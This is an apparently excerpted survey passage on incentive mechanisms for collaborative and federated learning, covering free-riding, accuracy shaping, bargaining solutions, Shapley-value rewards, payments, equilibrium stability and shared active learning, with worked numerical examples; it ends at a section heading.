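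The lower bound depends on participant 1 being the only one who can measure the first quantity. If another participant could take even a few measurements of it, the mechanism could compare them with participant 1's submission, and the proof would no longer apply.

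## Who receives the gains from sharing

Under the IR-constrained optimum for the three participants with different costs, participant 2's penalty is 3.41 lower than if she worked alone and participant 3's is 5.04 lower, but participant 1 gains nothing. Individual rationality allows this because it only limits how high each penalty can be. The designer still has to decide what to do with the gains. She can use them to get participants to collect more data, divide them as participants might if they bargained, or distribute them according to what each participant's data contribute.

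### Free-riding when costs differ

Karimireddy and colleagues want participants to collect as much data as possible. In their accuracy model with a_opt = 0.95 and k = 1, n points give an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√n. If each point costs 0.001, a participant working alone collects 100 points, for an accuracy of 0.75 and a utility of 0.65 after costs of 0.1.

Standard federated learning gives every participant a model trained on everyone's data, however little she contributed. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when the cost of collecting data differs between participants, only the one with the lowest cost contributes anything, and she collects as much as she would alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding. Suppose collecting a point costs a second participant 0.002 and a third 0.008. Once the first has collected 100 points, another point would add only 0.001 to the accuracy of the shared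 model, so the other two collect none. They still get a model with an accuracy of 0.75, while the first participant's utility remains 0.65, the same as if she had worked alone.

Karimireddy and colleagues add that if a task is too expensive for anyone to attempt alone, standard federated learning won't get it done either. This is true if one participant has the lowest cost, because she would have to collect all the data herself. But if several share the lowest cost, there can be another equilibrium in which the task gets done. For example, if ten participants each pay 0.005 per point, with a_opt = 0.9 and k = 10, none of them would attempt the task alone. But if each collects 7.4 points, the shared model has an accuracy of 0.16 and each participant has a utility of about 0.126. A participant who stopped collecting would save 0.037 but lose slightly more than that in model accuracy, so nobody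 wants to stop.

### Accuracy shaping

To prevent free-riding, Karimireddy and colleagues use accuracy shaping, which makes the accuracy of each participant's model depend on how much data she contributes. Let n_i° be the amount of data participant i would collect alone. Her reward follows a curve with three parts.

1. **Up to n_i° points**, she gets a model as accurate as one trained on her own data. She would collect this much anyway, so she needs no extra reward.
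2. **Beyond n_i° points**, each additional point raises the accuracy of her model by slightly more than c_i, the cost of collecting it. Her own data would no longer improve the model that much, so the server makes up the difference with the others' data.
3. **From n_i^max points on**, she gets the model trained on everyone's data. This is the amount at which the rising reward reaches the accuracy of the full model, so the server has nothing better to offer.

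The server can produce the intermediate models by training on part of the data or by adding noise. The table shows the curve for a participant with a cost of 0.001 in a very large pool, where the full model's accuracy is practically 0.95.

| Points she contributes | Accuracy from her own data | Accuracy she receives | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
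| 200 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The table leaves out the small bonus that makes each point between 100 and 300 worth collecting. If, for each point, the server raises accuracy by 1 per cent more than the point costs, the participant's best choice is to collect 298 points, which gives her a utility of 0.652. As the bonus shrinks to zero, her contribution approaches 300 points and her utility approaches 0.65.

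No mechanism that satisfies IR at equal contribution can get more than 300 points from her, because she can always get a utility of 0.65 by contributing 100. Since 300 points cost her 0.3, contributing more would leave her below 0.65 even at the highest possible accuracy, 0.95.

In smaller pools, the full model is less accurate, so the server can offer less. With two participants, each would contribute 200 points and get an accuracy of 0.85, while with 25, each would contribute 276 points and get 0.93. Their utility is 0.65 in both cases. The threat of a worse model keeps them contributing, but at equilibrium everyone gets the full model.

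Accuracy shaping can also get a group to take on a task that nobody would attempt alone. The ten participants who each pay 0.005 per point would each contribute 147 points and get an accuracy of 0.735. Each would also spend 0.735 on data, so her utility would be zero, the same as if she did nothing. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform can prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

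### Whether participants should gain nothing

The participants receive none of the gains from accuracy shaping. Karimireddy and colleagues write that the surplus improves the model and so benefits the people who use it. In their example of self-driving cars, more accurate models could prevent accidents, and companies would have no reason to fight a data-sharing law that left each of them as well off as before. The researchers argue that collecting the most data will probably do society the most good in the long term, even if free access to existing data does more good in the short term.

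Accuracy shaping also preserves the incentive to find cheaper ways to collect data. A participant who pays 0.008 per point would collect 25 points alone and 75 in a very large pool, with a utility of 0.35 either way. If she cut her cost to 0.001 per point, she would have to contribute 300 points to get the same model, and each additional point would earn her less accuracy. But her utility would still rise to 0.65, as it would if she worked alone.

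Participants would be better off with the free-riding that accuracy shaping is meant to prevent. The table compares five arrangements for 25 participants who each pay 0.001 per data point.

| Arrangement | Points each | Accuracy | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Standard pooling, work divided equally | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Plan with the highest total utility | 34 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
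| Full model in return for 100 points | 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy shaping | 276 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Compared with standard pooling, accuracy shaping raises accuracy by 0.18 but leaves the 25 participants worse off by 2.4 in total. Society gains if the model's users value accuracy at least about half as much as the participants together do, which seems a modest requirement for a medical or driving model.

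Accuracy shaping compares less favorably with the simpler rule of giving the full model to anyone who contributes 100 points. It adds only 0.016 to accuracy over that rule and leaves participants worse off by 4 in total, so users would have to value accuracy about ten times as much as all the participants together to make up for that loss. Karimireddy and colleagues' model doesn't include users, so we can't tell from it whether they do. It also doesn't show that users would receive the benefit, since companies could charge more for a better product.

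These figures also assume that each percentage point of accuracy is worth the same to a participant. Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, and suggest that a model with accuracy a could be worth 1/(1 − a)² − 1. An improvement from 98 to 99 per cent is then worth 7,500, while one from 48 to 49 per cent is worth about 0.15. If accuracy is valued this way, the last few points can justify a lot of additional data.

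Bornstein and colleagues also let participants keep part of the surplus. Their mechanism uses a similar three-part curve but adds payments. The server keeps a fixed share of the value it gets from the final model and pays the rest to participants, according to how much data each contributes beyond her solo amount. Participants still do at least as well as they would alone.

### Bargaining from the standalone penalty

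Bargaining theory studies how people might divide the gains from an agreement. It starts from the disagreement point, what each person gets if they fail to agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers of multi-agent systems have to specify this point but usually leave it implicit. In a data pool, the natural choice is each participant's standalone penalty, P_i, so her gain from agreeing is P_i − p_i, where p_i is her penalty under the agreed plan.

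The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the plan that maximizes the product of everyone's gains,

(P_1 − p_1) × (P_2 − p_2) × … × (P_m − p_m).

If one participant gains nothing, the product of the gains is zero, so the solution gives every participant a gain whenever possible. The solution also doesn't depend on the units in which each participant measures her penalty, because doubling one participant's gains doubles the product for every plan and leaves the best plan unchanged.

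The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, gives everyone the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) explains. Clinton and colleagues instead use "egalitarian" for a plan that minimizes the largest penalty, which in their example makes everyone's penalty equal. A participant who would do well alone therefore gains less from this plan than one who would do badly.

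The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every participant the same fraction of her maximum gain, which is the most she could gain without leaving anyone else worse off than working alone. The table shows these solutions for the three participants who pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per point. Working alone, they have penalties of 3.63, 5.14 and 6.32.

| Plan | Points collected by 1, 2 and 3 | Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 | Social penalty |
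|---|---|---|---|
| IR-constrained optimum | 71.2, 6.7, 0 | 3.63, 1.73, 1.28 | 6.64 |
| Equal penalties (Clinton and colleagues) | 40.7, 20.3, 13.4 | 2.69, 2.69, 2.69 | 8.06 |
| Nash | 35.3, 23.4, 15.7 | 2.51, 2.89, 2.92 | 8.31 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 27.9, 24.6, 22.0 | 2.26, 2.96, 3.54 | 8.77 |
| Equal gains (Kalai) | 13.5, 29.6, 31.4 | 1.79, 3.29, 4.48 | 9.56 |

(Clinton and colleagues print participant 1's penalty under the Nash solution as 2.50.)

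Participants collect about 74 points in total under each of the four bargaining plans, which differ only in who collects them. Each plan gives participant 1 a real gain by moving some of her work to participants with higher collection costs. Compared with the IR-constrained optimum, this raises the social penalty by 21 per cent with equal penalties, 25 per cent with the Nash solution and 44 per cent with equal gains. Even the highest social penalty among the plans is far below the 15.10 of working alone.

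Under the Nash solution, the participants gain 1.12, 2.25 and 3.41, in proportion to their costs per point. Moving one point of work from participant 3 to participant 1 lowers participant 3's cost by 0.1 and raises participant 1's by 0.033. The product of the gains is highest when these changes are the same percentage of each person's gain, so participant 3 must gain about three times as much as participant 1. If the gains are equal instead, each participant's penalty falls by 1.84, but the participant with the lowest cost per point does the least work.

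Clinton and colleagues' egalitarian plan, which minimizes the largest penalty, always satisfies individual rationality, even though it does not take standalone penalties into account. Any participant who can measure everything could collect the same data she would collect alone and give everyone else a copy. No one's penalty would then exceed her standalone penalty, so the largest penalty under the egalitarian plan, and therefore her own, cannot exceed it either.

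Unlike the Nash solution, this plan also works when some participants cannot measure a quantity at all. Those participants would have infinite penalties working alone, so every plan with finite penalties has an infinite product of gains, and maximizing the product doesn't single one out. Solutions that compare gains need a finite disagreement point, such as one that accounts for what participants already know.

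### Making participants keep to the bargain

A bargained plan only divides the work, so participants could still collect less data than they agreed to, or invent it. If they couldn't invent data, withholding the others' data from anyone who submits less than their full share would enforce any of the four bargained plans.

Clinton and colleagues prove that when participants can invent data, the Corrupt Based on Leverage mechanism is incentive compatible and individually rational starting from any individually rational plan. With one quantity to estimate, each participant's penalty is at most 8 times the penalty she would have if everyone complied with the bargain.

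In a small group, the bargained plan can still go unused. In the three-participant example, each participant's standalone penalty is less than four times their bargained penalty under both the Nash and equal-penalty plans, so the mechanism has all three work alone, regardless of the order in which the designer considers them.

The mechanism works much better in larger groups. Suppose 12 participants pay 0.01 per point and another 12 pay 0.02, with σ = 10. Under the equal-penalty plan, those with the lower cost collect about 24 points each, the others collect about 12, and everyone's penalty is 0.47. Standalone penalties are 2 and 2.83, more than four times as high, so nobody has to work alone. The plan also gives each participant exactly the minimum share that the mechanism needs to deter cheating, so the designer doesn't have to change it, and the noise that keeps participants honest less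 than doubles their penalties.

### Rewards in proportion to contribution

Hospitals that collected their data years ago have no work to divide, but they may still think that those with better data deserve better models. Researchers often measure contributions with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Let v(C) be the value of a model trained on the data of a group C. Suppose the participants join the pool one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in the model's value when it joins. Participant i's Shapley value, φ_i, is its average credit over all possible joining orders. The Shapley values add up to the value of the model trained on everyone's data.

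If the reward were a fixed sum of money, each participant's share could equal her Shapley value. But a designer can copy a model freely, so in 2020 Sim and colleagues proposed giving the largest contributor the full model and everyone else a model whose value is proportional to her Shapley value. They found that this can violate individual rationality. In their example, participant 1's data are worth 7 alone, participant 2's are worth 5, and the combined data are worth 8. The Shapley values are then 5 and 3, so participant 2 receives a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 she would have working alone.

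- Participant 1 adds 7 if she joins first and 3 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 5.
- Participant 2 adds 5 if she joins first and 1 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 3.

Participant 1 gets the full model, worth 8. Participant 2 should then get 3/5 of that, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 that her own data are worth.

The conflict arises because the two datasets contain largely the same information. When data overlap, a participant's Shapley value is at most the value of her own data, because her data add less when others have already joined. Scaling up everyone's reward so that the largest contributor gets the full model may not make up for this. Participant i's reward is still less than the value of her own data, v_i, whenever v_i/φ_i is greater than v(N)/φ*, where φ_i is her Shapley value, v(N) is the value of the full model and φ* is the largest Shapley value.

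The same thing can happen in the normal-mean model. Suppose one hospital has 100 samples and another has 50, and both the samples and the hospitals' shared normal prior for the mean have variance 100. On Sim and colleagues' measure of value, n samples are then worth ½ ln(n + 1). Their proportional rule would entitle the second hospital to a model worth about 44 samples, fewer than the 50 it already has.

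Sim and colleagues solve this by making rewards less than proportional to contributions. They set participant i's reward to

r_i = (φ_i/φ*)^ρ × v(N),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. Lowering ρ brings everyone's reward closer to the full model, and with ρ = 0 they all receive it. Individual rationality holds in the first example if ρ is at most 0.92, and for the two hospitals if it is at most 0.89. With ρ = 0.5, the second hospital would get a model worth 78 samples.

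A lower ρ raises the total value of the rewards but gives participants less reason to contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that such schemes assume participants are already willing to share the data they have. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* uses the same formula when participants add noise to their data for privacy.

The way Sim and colleagues produce the models also limits how much a participant can lose. The server combines her own data, without noise, with noisy copies of the others' data, so she keeps all the information in her own data however much noise the server adds. The server therefore cannot deliver a reward of 4.8 to a participant whose data are worth 5, and would have to either lower ρ or abandon proportional rewards.

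A model given as a reward can satisfy individual rationality on this measure and still make worse predictions. In experiments with data on diabetes and Californian house prices, Sim and colleagues found that the shared model predicted new cases worse than a participant's own model about 15 per cent of the time.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) credits participants with the percentage by which they improve a model instead of the absolute increase. Doubling a poor model's accuracy then counts for more than a larger absolute improvement to a good one. The ratio-based value worsens the conflict with individual rationality because it gives no credit for joining first. In the example with values of 7, 5 and 8, ρ would have to be at most 0.33.

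Sometimes no positive ρ is low enough to ensure that every participant does at least as well as working alone. If participant 1's data contained all of participant 2's, participant 2's data would add nothing once participant 1 had joined. Her ratio-based value would be zero, and so would her reward, although her data are worth 5 when she works alone. Filter and colleagues therefore leave individual rationality out of their main theorem and treat it separately.

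The Shapley value can also be used to test other mechanisms. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) calls a mechanism fully reciprocal if, at every equilibrium, each participant's benefit is at least her Shapley value.

### Combining models with money

If participants can pay each other, they can all receive the full model and settle the difference in money. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, set participant i's payment at

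mφ_i − v(N),

where a negative amount means that she pays. These payments add up to zero. In the example with values of 7, 5 and 8, participant 2 pays participant 1 a sum of 2. Participant 1 ends up with a model worth 8 and the payment, for a total of 10, and participant 2 ends up with 8 − 2 = 6. Both do better than the 7 and 5 they have alone.

In general, each participant ends up with mφ_i. She joins first in one of every m orders and is then credited with the full value of her own data, so mφ_i is at least that value. The scheme therefore satisfies individual rationality without an adjustment like ρ.

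Some participants can't afford their payments. Nguyen and colleagues give them a cheaper model, worth

v_i + λ_i(v(N) − v_i),

where λ_i is between 0 and 1. This is never below v_i, the value of her own data. If neither participant in the example has any money, they can only exchange contributions of equal value. Participant 2's data add 1 to participant 1's model, so participant 2 can receive an improvement of 1 in return, which gives her a model worth 6. With a budget of 1, she could buy a model worth 7. The server can produce such a model by starting from the participant's own and training it on the pooled data until it reaches the required accuracy.

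Nguyen and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, split among five parties that each held only some of the ten digits. Even without any money, all five obtained better models than the ones they trained alone. When the party that held only zeros received a budget, its model improved. Three other parties' models also improved, because they spent the money it paid them on better models.

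These guarantees depend on a common exchange rate between accuracy and money. In the example without budget limits, participant 2 pays 2 for an improvement of 3. If she valued accuracy at half the common rate, the improvement would be worth only 1.5 to her, and she would do better working alone.

*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage mechanism that combines money and models for parties that don't want to share their data.

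1. A trusted host asks each party's model for predictions on a public dataset and combines them into a weighted average. A party's contribution is its average weight, which equals its Shapley value in the game that the paper defines.
2. The host returns some of the combined predictions, which parties can use to improve their models. The largest contributor gets all of them, and the others get a share in proportion to their contributions. Parties can buy more, and the host distributes what they pay among the others, also in proportion to contributions.

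Suppose three parties have average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the public dataset has 1,000 items. They receive 1,000, 600 and 400 of the combined predictions. A party with weight φ_i that pays p receives additional predictions worth p/(1 − φ_i). If the third party pays 0.24, it gets another 0.3 of the dataset, or 300 predictions. Of that 0.24, the first party receives 0.15 and the second receives 0.09. The additional predictions are always worth at least the payment, measured in the mechanism's own units.

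More predictions don't guarantee a better model, however, because the combined predictions can be wrong. Hu, Xu and colleagues therefore prove only an approximate version of individual rationality, in which a party's error may rise by up to some amount ε. The size of ε depends on how accurate the combined predictions are, how many of them the party receives, and how well its own data represent the cases it wants to predict. It falls to zero only with unlimited data of perfect quality. In their experiments, parties consistently did at least as well as before. A party that can test the new model before using it can also go back to its old one, but it would not recover any money it had paid.

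## When participants want a fixed accuracy at the least effort

Some participants, like the self-driving car company whose model has to pass a safety test, need a certain accuracy and gain little from exceeding it. The benchmark for such a participant is the amount of data she would have to collect or label to reach her target alone, rather than a standalone penalty that trades error against cost. Individual rationality requires that she never have to contribute more than that amount to the pool.

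### Targets and solo requirements

In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) model participant i's accuracy as a function a_i(n_1, …, n_m) of how much data each participant contributes, and assume that other people's data never lower it. Each participant has a target accuracy t_i, and her solo requirement R_i is the smallest amount of data with which she reaches that target alone. A plan is individually rational if everyone reaches her target and no one contributes more than her solo requirement (n_i ≤ R_i for every i).

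Blum and colleagues study two other properties of plans in which everyone reaches her target.

- **Stable equilibrium.** No participant could collect less, while the others keep to the plan, and still reach her target.
- **Envy-free equilibrium.** No participant could swap amounts with someone who collects less and still reach her target.

Suppose two hospitals estimate the same mean from measurements with variance 100. Hospital 1 needs an error of at most 0.5 and hospital 2 an error of at most 1, so alone they would need 200 and 100 measurements. If each takes 100 and they share, both reach their targets, and hospital 1 does half the work it would do alone. This plan is individually rational and envy-free, but it isn't stable, because hospital 2 could stop measuring and still have an error of 1. In the only stable equilibrium, hospital 1 takes all 200 measurements and gains nothing from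 the pool.

Every stable equilibrium is individually rational. If a participant collected more than R_i, she could cut back to R_i and still reach her target, since the others' data can only help, so the plan would not be stable. An envy-free plan, however, may not be individually rational. If both hospitals took 200 measurements, neither could envy the other, but hospital 2 would be taking twice as many as it needs when working alone.

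### What the plan with the fewest points demands

The plan that minimizes the total amount of data can put far too much work on one participant. Blum and colleagues prove this with a group in which one participant's data are useful to everybody. Consider a version with one central laboratory and 100 others in ten groups of ten. Each laboratory needs the equivalent of 100 points of its own data. A point from the central laboratory is worth a tenth of a point to each of the others. A point from any other laboratory is worth a tenth of a point to the central laboratory and to the other members of its group, but nothing to laboratories in other groups.

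| Plan | Points from the central laboratory | Points from each other laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Fewest points in total | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fewest points with individual rationality | 100 | 47.4 | 4,837 |
| Best envy-free equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Stable equilibrium | 0 | 52.6 | 5,263 |

The plan that uses the fewest data points has the central laboratory collect ten times what it would need alone. At the stable equilibrium, it collects nothing because it gets more than it needs from the hundred others. The price of stability, which is the ratio of the total points collected at this equilibrium to the fewest possible, is 5.3. In groups with this structure, the ratio grows as roughly half the square root of the number of participants, and Blum and colleagues show that the best envy-free equilibrium loses efficiency at the same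 rate.

Most of this loss comes from individual rationality. The laboratories would need 4,837 points even if they would all follow any plan that required no more of them than working alone. Also requiring that no laboratory can gain by cutting back adds only 9 per cent.

When everyone contributes at a stable equilibrium, no other plan can meet the accuracy targets with fewer data points in total. Blum and colleagues prove this for cases like the example, in which accuracy is a weighted sum of contributions, any two participants' data are equally useful to each other, and everyone has the same target t. At such an equilibrium, everyone's accuracy is exactly t, since anyone above it would cut back. Under any other plan n′ that meets the targets, each participant's accuracy is at least t, so multiplying it by her equilibrium contribution n_i and summing over participants gives at least t ×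 Σn_i. Because the weights are symmetric, this sum also equals the sum of the equilibrium accuracies multiplied by the contributions under n′, which is t × Σn′_i. So n′ uses at least as many points as the equilibrium.

### When no plan is stable

A participant's best response is the least data she can collect and still reach her target, given what the others contribute. It is never more than R_i. Blum and colleagues show that a stable equilibrium exists if each participant's own data always raise her accuracy at some minimum rate and the others' data raise it at no more than some maximum rate. Small changes in the others' contributions then cause only small changes in her best response, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees a plan in which every participant is at her best response.

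If participants can only collect whole samples, there may be no plan that everyone would stick to. In Blum and colleagues' example, three participants sit in a circle, and each can take one sample or none. Each participant's sample reveals the label she needs and the label the next participant needs. Everyone wants perfect accuracy, so if at most one participant takes a sample, somebody is missing her label and would take one too. If two or three take samples, at least one of them already gets her label from the person before her, so she would stop.

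This example still has individually rational plans, because two samples are enough for all three participants and nobody takes more than the one she would need alone. The problem also disappears if the target is slightly lower and participants can take a sample with some probability. With a target of 98 per cent, it is stable for each participant to take her sample with probability 0.8, while she would need a probability of 0.96 if she worked alone.

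*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) avoids the problem by dropping the fixed target and letting participants weigh accuracy against effort. Under the paper's assumptions, the game has a single equilibrium, and the training method moves each participant's contribution toward that equilibrium during training. The method sets a minimum contribution for each participant, so individual rationality is guaranteed only if that minimum is no higher than what she would choose alone.

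### Cutting back and leaving early

In 2021, Blum and colleagues tested how far a common training method was from a stable equilibrium. They gave each of four participants 1,600 images of handwritten letters for training and 400 for checking accuracy. Two participants had mostly or only images that were hard to learn from, and the other two had easier ones. A small neural network started at about 55 per cent accuracy from earlier training and had to reach 70 per cent for every participant.

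Under federated averaging, the standard method, all four contributed at the same rate. In each of 100 runs where everyone used all their images, all four reached the target by the tenth pass through the data. When one randomly chosen participant used only a quarter of her images, she still reached the target 94 per cent of the time. Working alone, none of the four reached it with half their images or fewer. Blum and colleagues write that many participants would rather cut their contribution to between 25 and 1 per cent.

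The comparison method takes more data from participants who are still below their targets and less from those who have reached them. With this method, a participant who cut her contribution to a quarter succeeded only 45 per cent of the time, which gave her much less reason to cut it.

Participants can also save effort by leaving. In federated learning, the server sends everyone the current model in each round and cannot take it back, so participants can leave with a model that suits them. Those who stay lose access to the leavers' data and may have to make up the shortfall alone. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, simulated participants who left for good as soon as the model met their own targets. In one image-recognition task, average accuracy across all participants fell from about 46 per cent before anyone left to about 22 per cent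 after 500 rounds.

Han and colleagues propose a training method that keeps participants from leaving before the model is good enough for everyone. When a participant is close to her target, the server restricts the next updates to directions that barely change the model's performance on her data, while the model improves for the others. They prove that the method works under conditions that include the existence of a single model that suits all participants.

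### When it matters whose data they are

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies participants who each want a model that works on their own kind of cases. One experiment used two people's handwriting, keeping the training set the same size while varying each writer's share of it. The model did better on the first writer's characters as that writer's share rose. The total number of data points is therefore not enough to tell whether a participant has reached her accuracy target.

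In their model, each participant wants an error of at most ε on her own cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. Reaching this target is worth 1 to her, and each data point costs her c_i. They assume that c_i R_i, her cost of reaching the target alone, is below 1, so she would rather work alone than give up.

Pooling can greatly reduce the number of data points each participant must collect when one participant's rare cases are common for another. Suppose 98 per cent of Alice's cases are type A and 2 per cent are type B, while Bob's proportions are reversed. Both want an error of at most 1 per cent with probability 95 per cent, which requires at least one example of each type. If each contributes one point, the pool contains both types 96 per cent of the time, whereas either of them would need 149 points to meet the target alone.

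Alice and Bob collecting one point each is an equilibrium, but so is Alice collecting 149 points and Bob none. In the second case, Alice cannot collect fewer without missing her target, and Bob has no reason to collect any. Both equilibria are individually rational, even though the second takes 149 points in total and the first takes only 2.

Procaccia and colleagues also give an example with no equilibrium in which each participant picks a definite amount. It has the same structure as the example of three participants in a circle. They prove that an equilibrium always exists if participants can randomize, but it may be of little use to them. If taking a sample lowers utility by 0.1 in the circular example, one such equilibrium has each participant take a sample with probability 0.9. Her expected utility is then 0.9, the same as if she worked alone, and she misses her target 1 per cent of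 the time.

### An unbounded price of stability

Even the best equilibrium can require much more effort than the least-effort plan. In Procaccia and colleagues' proof, Alice has to classify many equally common kinds of case, of which either none or exactly one is positive. A rare marker among Bob's cases shows which of these is true, but Bob doesn't need to know, because the marker is so rare that he can get it wrong and still meet the accuracy target.

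Suppose ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, and Alice has 5,000 kinds of case. In every equilibrium Bob collects nothing, so Alice must see every kind to rule out a positive one, which takes about 53,800 points. If Bob collected about 23,000 points to find the marker, Alice would need only about 11,500, because she would have to find the positive kind if there were one but would no longer have to check every kind to show that there were none.

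The plan that uses the fewest points therefore takes about 34,500, and the price of stability is 1.6. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε. With δ still at 0.1, ε would have to be below 10⁻²⁹ for the ratio to reach 10 in this example. The square-root loss in Blum and colleagues' example is a more practical concern, because it is already large for a group of a hundred.

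Individual rationality accounts for the whole loss in this case too. Bob would not need to collect any data if he worked alone, so any plan that has him collect data leaves him worse off. The price of stability is 1 when measured against the best individually rational plan.

### What a coordinator can restore

Procaccia and colleagues then introduce a planner who decides how much data each participant collects and can enforce it. Finding the plan that requires the least data is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a given number of data points is enough for a single participant is NP-hard.

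The planner can use linear programming, a standard and fast optimization method, to find a plan that takes reasonably little effort. To tell apart two candidate models that disagree too often on some participant's cases, the pool needs at least one point on which they disagree. If the models disagree on a point from participant i with probability d_i, the chance that the pool contains no such point is the product of (1 − d_i)^n_i over all participants. The logarithm of this product is linear in the amounts n_i, so the planner can require it to be low enough for every such pair of models. With H candidate models, the plan requires at most 1 + ln H/ln(1/δ) times the minimum effort. In tests on handwriting with 5 to 50 candidate models, it used between 1.7 and 4.2 times as many points as the best plan.

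The planner needs to know what each participant's cases look like, and participants might lie about this to get less work. Procaccia and colleagues remove the temptation by paying each participant

c_i n_i + C_i,

where C_i is a constant that does not depend on her report. Her costs then cancel out, and she only wants the planner to meet her target, so honesty is best for her whatever the others report. For two participants, and under certain conditions on the payments and the planner's algorithm, they show that no other payment rule achieves this.

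A truthful participant gets a utility of 1 + C_i, compared with 1 − c_i R_i alone. Individual rationality therefore allows the planner to charge her up to c_i R_i, her cost of working alone, to help pay for the data. But the planner can't base the fee on what she reports, because she could then lower it by lying. Bob, who needs no data, would refuse to pay any fee. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that the scheme generally needs outside money or another way of sharing costs.

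### Sharing the work of labelling

Sometimes participants already have their data, and most of the effort goes into labelling them. A hospital may have thousands of scans but need a specialist to read each one. Active learning reduces this work by using the labels so far to choose which item to label next, and stopping once those labels determine the rest. *FAIR* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an individually rational form of collaborative active learning for researchers who share costly experimental data.

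In *Incentivized Collaboration in Active Learning*, Cohen and Shao (2024) study participants who each want to know the labels of all their own items. The labels follow a common rule, and everyone knows how likely each possible rule is. A participant's benchmark is the number of items she would expect to label if she ran a given algorithm on her own items alone.

In their simplest example, an item is positive if its value is at least some threshold, which is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Participant 1 has items with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and participant 2 has items with values 0.3, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7. Alone, each has to label two items to find the threshold. Together, they need to label only one each. Participant 1 labels the item at 0.5, and participant 2 then labels the one at 0.3 if that item is positive, or the one at 0.7 if it is negative.

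Cohen and Shao prove that an algorithm that minimizes the expected total number of labels is always individually rational when run on the pooled items. Suppose such an algorithm required six labels on average from a participant who needed only four alone. She could label her own items first, using four labels, and the algorithm could then run as before, looking up her answers as needed. The expected total would fall by two without changing anyone else's work, so the original algorithm could not have minimized it.

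Once a participant has found the labels of all her own items, she has nothing more to contribute, so the group cannot ask her for more work than she would do alone. This argument fails for the 101 laboratories, because the central laboratory needed only 100 points for itself but the others wanted 1,000.

### When a fast algorithm leaves someone worse off

Finding the algorithm that uses the fewest labels is NP-hard, even approximately, within a certain factor. Participants might instead use a fast greedy algorithm that always labels the item whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely, given what is already known. The expected number of labels it uses is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. But Cohen and Shao show that running it on pooled items can greatly increase one participant's work.

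In their example, participant 1 has items A1 and A2 and a long list of others, L1, L2 and so on. Participant 2 has one item, B. With probability 1/4, every item is negative. Otherwise, exactly one of A1 and A2 is positive, and so is exactly one item on the list, most likely an early one. So if A1 and A2 are both negative, participant 1 knows that her whole list is negative too.

When she works alone, the greedy algorithm starts with L1. If L1 is negative, it moves to A1 and then, if necessary, A2. With 20 items on the list, she labels about 2.7 on average.

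In the pool, B and L1 are equally good first choices, since each is positive half the time. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favor of B. If B is negative, A1's chance of being positive falls to 1/4, while L1's is 1/3, so the algorithm picks L1. If L1 is also negative, L2 has a 1/6 chance and A1 has 1/8. The next item on the list always looks slightly more informative than A1, so when everything is negative, the algorithm works through all 20 items, although labelling A1 and A2 would have been enough. Participant 1 now labels about 6.4 items on average. With 100 items on the list, she would label about 26, while her average alone would still be 2.7.

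Cohen and Shao repair this with a procedure that works for any algorithm.

1. For each participant, calculate the expected number of labels in the pool and alone.
2. Have everyone who would do worse in the pool label her own items first, as she would alone.
3. Run the algorithm on the pooled items. When it asks for a label that one of these participants has already found, supply the answer without any new work.

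No participant does worse than they would working alone, and the expected total number of labels never rises. In the example with 20 items, the total falls from 7.4 labels to 3.7. Neither participant gains, however, because participant 1 still labels about 2.7 items and participant 2 still labels one.

To make everyone strictly better off, Cohen and Shao occasionally use a different procedure, in which one participant waits until all the others have labeled their items and then labels only what she cannot infer from their answers. Each participant has a small chance of going last. This lowers each participant's expected work below her benchmark, provided that she can sometimes learn something about her own labels from the others'. It increases the expected total work, but the designer can make that increase arbitrarily small.

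These guarantees assume that participants commit to the procedure before it starts and report their labels honestly. Cohen and Shao leave open the problem of unreliable labels.

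## When data differ: models that hurt some participants, and groups that would rather leave together

In most of the models so far, honest data from others never harmed a participant, though they might be of little use to her. They can harm her when participants study different populations and share a single model. If a treatment works better on one hospital's patients than on another's, an average over both is slightly wrong for each. Pooling then reduces random error but adds bias, and the added bias can outweigh the reduction. A hospital can therefore do worse than it would alone, even if everyone shares honestly and the data cost nothing.

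### When pooling raises the error

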